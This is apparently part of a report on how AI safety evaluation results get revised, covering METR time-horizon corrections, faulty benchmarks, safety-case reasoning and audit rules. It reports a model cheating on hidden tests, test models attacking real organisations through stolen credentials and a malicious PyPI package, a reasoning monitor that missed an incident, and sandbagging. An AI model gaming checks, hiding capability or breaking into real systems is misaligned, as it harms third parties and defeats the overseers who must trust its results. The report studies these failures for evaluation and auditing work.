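In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. It also removed 15 old tasks and changed the description or estimated human time of 53 others, because some had been confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. GPT-5's time horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Because the horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

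METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the revised horizons probably measure a slightly different quantity. METR also moved its tests from its own software to AISI's Inspect. On the old tasks, two of the five models it compared scored significantly worse with Inspect, and GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. METR takes this as a sign that its own software had elicited slightly better performance from them. On the new tasks, the choice of software made very little difference.

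The correction of March 2026 fixed an actual mistake. METR estimates a horizon by fitting this curve to a model's results:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%. METR (2026) explains that the old fitting procedure used regularisation, which penalised large values of *β* and so made every curve too shallow.

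A shallow curve exaggerates the horizon of a strong model. Such a model succeeds at most of METR's tasks, so its 50% point lies near the edge of the data and depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If a model's results imply that it completes 80% of tasks lasting 1.2 hours, the curve falls to 50% at 12.1 hours with *β* = 0.60 and at 14.9 hours with *β* = 0.55.

METR's correction lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to just under 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives the earlier figure as the one in METR's first report. METR recorded the correction in the list of updates on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes the estimates.

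Other reasonable choices would have moved the figure further. Using only METR's private tasks gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also tried counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass, which lowered the model's horizon to 9 hours because removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. The March correction lies well within METR's confidence intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction, mostly because METR has so few tasks.

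A lower horizon can only strengthen a conclusion that a model's risk is low, so the correction gave no reason to reopen any such conclusion. In May 2026, however, METR challenged one without revising any score. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion, but did not show that it was false.

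### One model, three time horizons

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on a single scoring rule. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

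| How METR counted detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, but it may have cheated only because that was easier. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considered none of the three resulting values a robust measurement.

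METR still concluded that the model was not significantly better than the best existing systems at software and research, and that it fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. METR based this on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in capabilities. Changing how the cheating is counted would therefore leave the main evidence for the conclusion in place, but an error in OpenAI's scores or a break in the trend might weaken it.

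Older time horizon estimates may also count runs in which models cheated without being caught. METR looks for cheating with language models and keyword searches, and several people review the flagged runs. METR (2026) found in a progress report that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. According to Metavert, agents cheated in at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. If METR kept the transcripts from older models, a better detector could find more cheating in them and lower those models' estimated horizons, even if nobody can run the models any more.

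METR was somewhat reassured that the model had cheated fairly openly and that OpenAI had detected and reported other incidents, because more serious misalignment would probably have come to light too. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to hide them.

### Faulty tests

Some results change because the test was faulty. Glazunov and Brand found a fault in the other group of Meta's tests they ran, in which a model has to crash a program. With Naptime and twenty attempts, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76, up from 0.16 in Meta's results. They then noticed that some of the programs crashed if the input contained almost any character other than a letter or digit, which made them much easier to crash than intended. After they removed this shortcut, the score fell to 0.55. Stronger elicitation had still improved the score, but by less than it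 first appeared.

SWE-bench Verified gives a model real software problems and uses automatic tests to check its fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, about 28% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of these problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which can lower scores. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, which can raise scores, and it stopped regarding the benchmark as a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the findings in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

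About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or roughly 16%, are flawed. A capable model could lose up to that much of its score despite correct work, while a model that remembered the accepted solution could pass without the skill to find it. An auditor can't correct a score for both faults without knowing how often each affected that model. Anthropic's researchers measured evaluation awareness on the same benchmark. These faults are separate from it, because a memorised answer or a bad test changes the score whether or not the model recognises that it is being evaluated.

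In June 2026, Epoch AI updated FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, to address errors in 42% of the problems. As part of this update, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) replaced the original 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest level, with a corrected set of 43.

Errors on this scale matter most for high scores. Suppose errors had made it impossible to get credit for 21 of the original 50 problems. A model that solved three of the others would have scored 6% on the full set and about 10% on the 29 sound problems, both poor scores. A model that solved all 29 would have scored only 58% on the full set, and an auditor might have concluded that it still had much room to improve.

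Neither benchmark is a safety test, so these corrections affect a safety conclusion only if an auditor relied on the score. If the tests rejected correct code, the argument that a model codes too badly to be dangerous is weaker. The memorised solutions weaken any argument that cites a high coding score as a reason for concern.

### Old records searched again

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered from stored records that its models had attacked real organisations during tests. It began searching the records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that several of its own models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off, and had found three incidents by 24 July. The affected organisations it had contacted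 by the end of the month had not noticed anything.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that each required the model to break into a fictional computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected. Fortune (2026) reported that the models "broke out" of the test environment, although by Anthropic's account the connection was already open.

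Six runs were involved:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials it stole from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.
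- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's web application.

The earliest of these incidents took place in April. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar criticised Anthropic for leaving it undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic accepts that it and its partner Irregular, which had built the tests, could have reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic could therefore have found the incidents earlier, without a new method, if it had searched for them.

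The July search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it in an assessment that Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September. The search had relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which staff found in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and an initial filter flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

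Finding all four known incidents is a useful but weak check on the larger search. A search that misses about half of all incidents could also pass, since with a 47% chance of finding each one, it would find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The known incidents may also have been easier to find than any that remain.

In March, before the January incident was discovered, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low, though not negligible. METR's confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. The January incident doesn't contradict METR's conclusion, since it involved an earlier version in a test and was not a catastrophe. But it had gone unnoticed for two months by the time of METR's review, so the absence of known incidents was weaker evidence than it seemed.

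### How the stored transcripts changed the explanation

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted this as their reason for attacking real systems. In September, it partly withdrew this explanation and said "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It now also attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness.

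Much of the evidence for this change came from resampling, in which researchers restart the model partway through a stored transcript, often after editing what it has seen, and check whether it acts differently. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed its tool outputs one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than Mythos 5 had been during the incident.

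Resampling also weakened a reassuring result in Anthropic's first report. The internal research model had stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. When researchers reran the episode, the model continued its attack in most cases, so the original outcome may have been luck. Resampling produced a more favourable result for Opus 4.7, which went ahead much less often when given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

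Researchers also ran newer monitoring systems on the old transcripts. Systems that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. A developer that had kept only scores could not have done this reanalysis. It would have known how many hidden texts each model retrieved, but not which machines the model had broken into on the way.

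The transcripts left some questions unanswered. Anthropic's interpretability evidence only weakly suggests that Mythos 5's statements differed from its internal state. In a simulated copy of that incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how far these rates apply to real systems. Anthropic has given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

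This revision changed a safety conclusion more than any other in this section. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and the company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The incidents disprove any conclusion that these models would not attack real systems during a security test. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack and, as Anthropic points out, released models have safeguards that the tested versions lacked.

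### Which way results move

| Revision | Before | After | Effect on the result | Safety conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's buffer overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 | 1.00 | More capable | Lost support, but critics agreed with it |
| DeepMind's AI research test | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | More capable | No known change |
| METR's new tasks, GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | More capable | No known change |
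| METR's new tasks, late-2023 GPT-4 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | Less capable | No known change |
| METR's corrected curve, Opus 4.6 | About 14.5 hours | 12.0 hours | Less capable | No known change |
| Removal of the shortcut in Meta's crash tests, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.76 | 0.55 | Less capable | No known change |
| Anthropic's search of old test runs | No known breaches | Four incidents | Less safe | Weakened, and in part rebutted |

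Better elicitation nearly always raises a capability estimate, partly because researchers who get a lower score with a new prompt or tool keep the old score as the better measure of what the model can do. Similarly, a search for harmful incidents can only add to the number known, unless someone decides that an incident was recorded by mistake. The upward revisions therefore don't show that a typical published score is too low by a similar amount.

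Changes to scoring and tests, by contrast, can move results in either direction. METR's new tasks raised some horizons and lowered others, and the faults in SWE-bench Verified could have raised or lowered a model's score. Auditors can't assume that a correction will make a model look more dangerous, since Opus 4.6's time horizon fell when it was corrected, and GPT-4 Turbo's score fell after Glazunov and Brand removed the shortcut.

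The size of a change in a score is also a poor guide to its importance for safety. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose twentyfold on tests that were still far easier than a real attack. Anthropic's search changed no benchmark score, but it found harm to real organisations and led the company to revise its account of how its models behave.

### Why these cases give no base rate

People learn of a revision only if somebody rechecks a result, finds a difference and publishes it. They rarely hear about checks that confirmed the original, or about results that would change if somebody checked them. Suppose researchers published 1,000 evaluation results, rechecked only the 20 most doubtful and revised ten. The other 980 could be almost all sound or mostly wrong, and the published revisions would be the same.

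*Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models but reran none of the evaluations, so it can't estimate how many results would change with a newer model or better elicitation. Rerunning them would often be difficult, because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available stated when the evaluation took place. Of the full-text papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on.

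METR's January 2026 revision comes closer to an unselected sample, because METR re-estimated many models at once and didn't choose them for having suspicious results. Its comparison lists old and new horizons for seven models. Five horizons rose and two fell, and the median absolute change was 29%. But this is one measure from one organisation, and METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. It left out some that were far from the frontier, some that needed major scaffolding changes and some that were no longer publicly available.

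To estimate how often safety evaluation results change, researchers would have to repeat a random sample of old evaluations with current methods and publish every outcome, including the results that didn't change. They would need the original models, or at least full transcripts, but developers withdraw many models within a few years of release.

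## Which safety conclusions withstand a better method

An auditor can't say how likely a later method is to overturn a particular result, but can choose how to word the conclusion, and some wordings remain valid after findings that would undermine others.

Suppose a company wants to release a model called Heron but worries that it could take over a business's computer network without human help. Six security experts spend 400 hours trying to get Heron to do this on 40 simulated networks. They can fine-tune Heron and give it any tool available in March 2026. Heron takes over none of the networks.

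### Claims, argument steps and evidence

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a method for writing safety cases in engineering, which researchers have since applied to AI. Each case is a tree with a claim at the top. The claim is a statement about the system and its surroundings that is either true or false. Argument steps connect it to smaller claims that together should imply it. The evidence is at the bottom, with a reason to think it supports the claims directly above it.

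If the top claim is that Heron cannot take over a network of this kind, the evidence is the record of 40 failures. That record directly supports only the claim that the experts did not obtain a takeover. To conclude that Heron cannot do it, the company must add the usual assumption that the tests would have revealed the skill. Bloomfield and Rushby call such an addition a side claim. They want every step of the finished case to be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the claims below it are. Any doubt must then be about a particular claim, and here it is plainly about the side claim.

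They also ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure they discuss is

(*P*(*e*|*c*) − *P*(*e*|not *c*)) / (*P*(*e*|*c*) + *P*(*e*|not *c*))

Here *c* is the claim that Heron lacks the skill, and *e* is the evidence that the experts obtained no takeover. If Heron lacks the skill, *e* is practically certain. If the company thinks the experts would have missed a real skill only 20% of the time, the measure is (1 − 0.2)/(1 + 0.2), or about 0.67. If it later learns that the tools of March 2026 miss such skills 80% of the time, the measure falls to about 0.11. The 40 failures are still on record, but they now barely distinguish a harmless Heron from a dangerous one. This is a numerical example of undercutting defeat, though Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise people to use grades such as low, medium and high.

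In Assurance 2.0, the developer deliberately searches for defeaters and records them in the case with the response to each. A separate team can help by writing a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. A countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed. The developer may answer a defeater by showing that it is mistaken, or by changing the system or the case so it no longer applies. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), the case is complete only once the developer has accepted any defeaters that remain.

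The same work describes a simple count, the number of resolved defeaters written beside the total. If the company has answered all ten known objections to its case for Heron, the count is 10|10. When somebody publishes a better elicitation method, the count becomes 10|11 until the company responds. The count doesn't show how serious the eleventh objection is.

Small doubts about the parts of a safety argument also add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in all seven (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 95% confidence in each, confidence in all seven would be only about 70%.

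### Whether "it cannot" can be indefeasible

Bloomfield and Rushby consider a conclusion justified if it is indefeasible, meaning that the developer has dealt with every doubt anyone has identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. This standard allows residual doubts if the developer has examined them and made a conscious decision about each, so it doesn't require certainty. A case falls short if there may be doubts nobody knows about, or known doubts nobody has addressed.

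The obvious reason to doubt the claim that Heron cannot take over a network is that somebody may find a better way to elicit the skill. Naptime's results with GPT-4 Turbo make this a credible doubt about any skill that a model only narrowly seems to lack. The company can't examine a method that doesn't exist yet, so listing "future methods" as a residual doubt and accepting it would mean little unless the company had some reason to think that no such method would change the conclusion.

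This standard would not rule out every engineering claim. A bridge may also fail in a way that nobody has thought of, but engineers have theories of loads and materials that limit how it could fail. There is no comparable theory of what elicitation could bring out of a language model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) similarly write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that no principled method can show whether evaluators have elicited a model's best performance.

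A conclusion that a model lacks a capability might still meet the standard if the model were far from having it. *Safety Cases* (2024) uses GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as an example of a system that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But it warns that later advances in scaffolding could make deployed systems dangerous, so it asks developers to show a large margin of safety. Frontier models are the least likely to have such a margin for dangerous skills because they are the most capable models available. A conclusion that a frontier model lacks a skill could perhaps be impossible to overturn if the skill is far beyond the model, but probably not if the model seems close to acquiring it.

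### Three conclusions about one model

The company could draw any of these conclusions about Heron:

- **Cannot:** Heron cannot take over a network of this kind.
- **Not obtained:** Six experts with 400 hours, fine-tuning access and the tools of March 2026 did not get Heron to take over any of 40 simulated networks.
- **Harm limited:** Even if Heron can take over a network, it would do little damage, because it runs only on the company's servers and staff would detect an attack and cut off access in time.

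Different findings defeat each of them:

| Later finding | Cannot | Not obtained | Harm limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| With new scaffolding, Heron takes over 12 of the 40 networks | Rebutted | Stands | Stands, if the company had assumed a skilled attacker |
| A probe suggests that Heron recognised the networks as tests and held back | Undercut | Stands | Stands, unless the company tested detection on Heron's own attacks |
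| Logs show that a bug stopped the fine-tuning from running | Undercut | Rebutted | Stands |
| Somebody steals Heron's weights | Stands | Stands | Undercut |
| In a drill, staff take a day to stop an attack that needs an hour | Stands | Stands | Undercut |

If it were well supported, "cannot" would be the most useful conclusion for the company, because it would justify releasing Heron in any form, even with published weights and no safeguards against this kind of attack. It is also the only one of the three that better elicitation can directly refute.

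"Not obtained" is very hard to overturn because it describes a past event. Only an error in the report, such as the failed fine-tuning, would make it false. But the company can learn little from it about what will happen after release. Even if attackers used the same procedure on similar networks, 40 failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, someone who attacked 50 networks would have a 97% chance of taking over at least one.

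To use "not obtained" in a decision, the company must also assume something about attackers, for example that the criminals it worries about have less skill, time and access than its six experts. That assumption can become false even though the report remains true. If criminals in September can download scaffolding that nobody had in March, they may succeed where the experts did not.

"Harm limited" is the conclusion closest to what the company needs to know, and better elicitation shouldn't affect it, since the conclusion already assumes that Heron has the skill. But the company has to apply that assumption throughout. If it expects staff to notice attacks because Heron is clumsy, new scaffolding that makes Heron less clumsy also weakens the argument about harm. "Harm limited" covers only one way of releasing the model, and a better attack on the safeguards could overturn the conclusion.

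A developer can be more confident in a safety conclusion that claims less. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with safety integrity levels, which engineering standards number from 1 (low) to 4 (high). A developer who is 90% confident that a system meets level 3 might be 99% confident that it is better than level 2, and the weaker claim may be enough for the decision. Barrett, Fox and colleagues apply this to AI. A developer could claim that a model poses no cyber risk, or claim with more confidence that the chance of harm above a stated size is below a stated figure.

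### When elicitation sets a limit on risk

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, explains how a developer might infer a limit on risk from evaluators' failure to obtain a capability. Redwood defines a capability evaluation as one that sets an upper bound on how badly a model will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be the number of backdoors the model inserts into a company's code each month. Evaluators build a similar task, get the best performance they can from the model, and use the result to estimate what it could do in deployment.

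Evaluators get this limit by replacing the people or the model they don't trust with a "bounding adversary" that is at least as dangerous. Redwood calls this human-bounding elicitation when a red team stands in for malicious users. Its example is 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists acting alone. The contractors probably outnumber these terrorists and have more skill. If other researchers publish a better method, the contractors can use it too.

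Better methods can overturn a claim that something cannot be done, but not necessarily a comparison between evaluators and attackers. That comparison stays valid only if the red team keeps up with new methods. Heron's six experts finished in March, so their result is weak evidence about attackers who use tools from September.

Redwood's argument applies directly only while the model and its surroundings stay fixed. Redwood warns that fine-tuning and scaffolding may improve so much that a model with published weights becomes far more dangerous after release. A developer could not assemble a red team to stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community", in Redwood's words. If the weights stay secure on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation as methods improve and respond if it finds a dangerous capability. Once the weights are public, people may still learn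 of the danger from a later evaluation, but the developer can't take the model back.

Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept part of this argument and agree that misuse evaluations need to find only what human attackers could get a model to do, not everything it could do. They think this is possible in principle but that current evaluations very probably miss important threats. Evaluators may have an advantage over attackers because they can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training. They lose much of that advantage if attackers steal the weights, and even with it, evaluators may not match a government's experts.

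Evaluators need a different substitution when a model might hold back of its own accord. In what Redwood calls generalisation-bounding elicitation, they build a model that behaves as badly as the untrusted one might in use. They often do this by fine-tuning the untrusted model to do the dangerous task, hoping that training removes any sandbagging. Redwood describes an evaluator with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the rest. If the model sandbags on only one task, and that task is in the test group, training may leave the sandbagging unaffected. Similarly, Oak still sandbagged on hacking exercises after training on other subjects.

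Researchers can check such training on password-locked models, but Redwood points out that these checks cover only abilities they already know how to observe. Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody can write training examples for a skill beyond any human's. These limits make elicitation a better basis for claims about misuse by ordinary criminals than for claims about a very capable model acting on its own.

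Redwood's upper bounds are consistent with the proof that passing a behavioural test sets only a minimum on a model's ability, because those bounds depend on further assumptions about attackers, training and use.

### How much elicitation is enough

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's aim for evaluations, which is to find the score a model could reach with as much fine-tuning, prompting and extra computation as a motivated attacker would use. They acknowledge that this effort has no clear stopping point, because somebody can always improve a model's performance a little more.

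A cautious developer could put more effort into elicitation than any likely attacker would, allowing for differences in skill. Shah and colleagues think this would probably be too conservative and a poor use of effort that could go into other safety work. They leave open how much effort is right. They also warn that if a developer does too little elicitation before a wide release, a new technique may later show that the safeguards were inadequate.

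A developer can at least explain why its effort matches the attackers it has in mind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers on this and gave 50% to one whose framework listed prompting, fine-tuning and tools but did not relate them to what attackers were likely to do.

Safety margins can make up for some of what elicitation misses. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) suggests setting cautious thresholds, so that a developer acts while a model's measured score is still well below the dangerous level. Redwood Research likewise accepts that some sandbagging may remain after training, provided the margin is large enough to cover it.

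Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of certain hacking tasks. If future elicitation methods could at most double today's scores, the company should act when a model scores 30%. But GPT-4 Turbo's score rose twentyfold. To allow for an increase that large, the company would have to act at 3%, a score many harmless models might reach. A safety margin is only as reliable as the company's estimate of how much later methods could raise scores, and past cases don't help much with that estimate because the gains differed so much between models.

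Another kind of margin covers the time between evaluations. Shah and colleagues explain that developers can't test a model continuously while they improve it, so they look for signs that it is some distance from a dangerous capability. Developers measure this distance in months or in "effective compute", which counts improvements in algorithms as well as computing power. They want to have safeguards ready before the model crosses the threshold.

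Barnett and Thiergart doubt that these buffers will always give enough warning. A model might show the warning signs and gain the dangerous capability at the same time. A better elicitation method could also reveal both at once, without any further training of the model. A buffer meant to cover growth in capability therefore may not cover improvements in measurement, and developers need to allow for each separately.

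### A real safety case under review

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The company argued that the model would need both the stealth of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests showed it did not have both.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports a review of this case by a six-person team led by Stephen Barrett, using Assurance 2.0. The team judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not reliably show such stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in use. They reached the same two judgements about situational awareness. The reviewers therefore found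 the gap between "not obtained" and "cannot" in a real case before anyone had applied a better method to it.

The reviewers also challenged the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. If that premise is wrong, no elicitation method can fix it. They cited the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. Their other main example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012, is less convincing because they put the financial threshold for severe harm at $1 billion.

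DeepMind itself had listed several defeaters, but the reviewers said it had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable. The case therefore fell short of indefeasibility. The reviewers still considered it unusually explicit compared with other developers' safety arguments. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research, and they held it to the stricter standard required for a deployment decision.

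In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to reuse DeepMind's argument. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, that wanted a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that share a workspace with people. Their safety case kept DeepMind's argument as an inability branch and added branches about controls, such as monitoring the code the agent writes.

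They listed 18 defeaters to the whole case. Eleven concerned the inability branch, and they had resolved none of these. For instance, the agent might recognise the evaluations and change its behaviour, or gain abilities from tools and memory that the tested model lacked. They concluded that there was "a strong case for removing the inability related branch" and planned to delete it. Many of these objections would defeat an argument based on inability alone, but they matter less if the controls would work against a capable agent.

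The paper also predicts that inability arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable models. Its example is the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face. The incident is good evidence that those agents have these abilities, but weaker evidence about other dangerous skills, which a model may still be far from having. Shah and colleagues had already predicted in 2025 that inability arguments about misaligned models might soon stop applying.

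RobotCorp's case is still unfinished after the branch is deleted. The agent might act faster than staff can respond, and several controls might fail for the same reason. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues rated both problems as serious and had not resolved either. They also had no evidence yet that the new controls would work. They therefore changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in controls and evidence. The study tested a method on an imaginary company, so it shows that one inability argument was a poor foundation, but not that arguments from control succeed.

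DeepMind's argument depended partly on controls, because it assumed that the company's own staff would oversee the model. Customers who buy the model don't get that oversight. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues say that a true inability case, which makes no such assumption, would still be very useful to customers because it would apply wherever they used the model.

### Whether a revisable conclusion is worth having

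Some researchers think that testing only a model's outputs cannot certify that it is safe. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can robustly rule out danger from an autonomous model this way, because the model may use abilities that its evaluators failed to find. If it is misaligned, it might also do serious harm during training or internal use, before an outside audit begins. The reviewers of DeepMind's case add that in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, product tests are never enough by themselves. Regulators and companies in those industries also examine how an organisation designs, builds and manages its products.

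A safety conclusion can be useful even if it holds only within stated limits and as of a given date. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some doubt always remains and warn that too much caution can lead people to reject good systems. Redwood thinks companies may reasonably use simplified arguments in the near term if these are clear and well motivated. If auditors had to show that no future method could change their findings, no audit could succeed. A thorough audit would count for no more than a careless one, and the company would still have to decide whether to release the model, but with less information.

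These positions are closer than they appear. Barnett and Thiergart value evaluations as proof of what a model can do and, under demanding conditions, as a check on misuse. Bloomfield and Rushby wouldn't treat a set of test scores as a complete safety case. They disagree about how much a company may risk on a conclusion that might later fail. The acceptable risk depends largely on whether anyone could act in time if it did.

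If Heron runs on the company's servers and the main worry is misuse by ordinary criminals, "not obtained" can be a reasonable basis for release. The company can repeat the tests when better tools appear and restrict access if Heron does worse. If the company plans to publish the weights, the same conclusion supports release much less strongly, because the company couldn't reverse it. The support is weakest for a model that might do irreversible harm on its own, since the first sign of a mistake could be the harm itself. In both cases, those who reject certification from outputs alone have the better argument.

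A safety conclusion tied to a date is also useful only if someone revisits it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues limit RobotCorp's top claim to three months and require new validation after a change of model before the agent may add code again. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had found a less cautious arrangement in the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind assumed that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, models it developed before the next scheduled test would stay below the dangerous level. But developers try to improve situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth, because they make products more useful. The reviewers therefore wanted the safety case to state which observed behaviour would invalidate it, so that nobody would have to wait for the next test to withdraw it.

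## When existing rules require a result to be reopened

A safety conclusion that holds only as of a given date needs a rule for when it should be reviewed. Financial auditors, testing laboratories and anti-doping bodies already have such rules. Auditors reopen a finished result when a new fact emerges, laboratories when they find a mistake in their own work, and anti-doping bodies when a better test becomes available. The rules for AI developers are newer. For a model that nobody has changed, the most important question is whether a better test is enough to require a review.

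### Facts that come to light after an audit

A company's yearly accounts carry a report giving an outside auditor's opinion on them. The Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 560* (2025), the UK version of an international auditing standard, sets out what the auditor must do about facts that emerge later. Once the company has issued its accounts, the auditor has no duty to keep checking them, but must act if they learn of a fact that might have changed the report.

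Suppose an auditor signs a report in March on accounts that include £5 million owed by a customer and learns in June that the customer went bankrupt in February. The auditor must discuss this with the company's management, work out whether the accounts need amending, and ask what management intends to do. If management amends them, the auditor checks the amendment and reviews how the company is informing everyone who received the old version. The auditor then issues a new report that refers to the earlier one and points readers to the reason for the change.

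If management does nothing, the auditor must warn the company that they will try to stop people relying on the old report, and then do so. In the UK, one way is to speak at the company's annual general meeting, where the auditor has a legal right to be heard.

It matters when the fact arose. If the customer went bankrupt in May, the March report was right when the auditor signed it, and UK law has no procedure for revising accounts because of a later event. The same distinction applies between a model that somebody altered after its evaluation and one that had a hidden property all along.

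The threshold for acting is low because the fact only has to be one that *may* have changed the report. An undercutting defeater would probably qualify. For example, if the auditor learns that somebody forged a bank's letter confirming a balance, the balance may still be correct, but the auditor would have wanted other evidence for it.

An auditor needn't apply a better auditing technique to last year's accounts, because the technique is not a fact about the company. But if someone else applies it and finds that money is missing, the auditor has to respond. The standard therefore depends on someone happening to find the problem. It also doesn't specify which records to keep, though without the working papers from the original audit, the auditor could hardly judge whether the new fact would have made a difference.

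### Laboratory work that breaks its own rules

Accredited laboratories follow the ISO/IEC 17025 standard. *Non-conformance management*, a training lecture from the International Atomic Energy Agency, reproduces the standard's clauses on "nonconforming work", which is work that departs from the laboratory's own procedures or from what it agreed with the customer. The laboratory must assess how serious the departure is, including its effect on previous results. Where necessary, it must notify customers and recall the work. It must also keep records of the departure and how it responded.

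A laboratory might calibrate a scale in January and find in June that it has drifted out of tolerance. Nobody knows when the drift began, so the laboratory has to consider everything it has weighed since January. *Section 7.10 Nonconforming Work* (2021), from the laboratory accreditation body PJLA, uses the term "reverse traceability" for working back from the faulty instrument to the statements customers received. This is possible only if the laboratory recorded which instrument produced each result.

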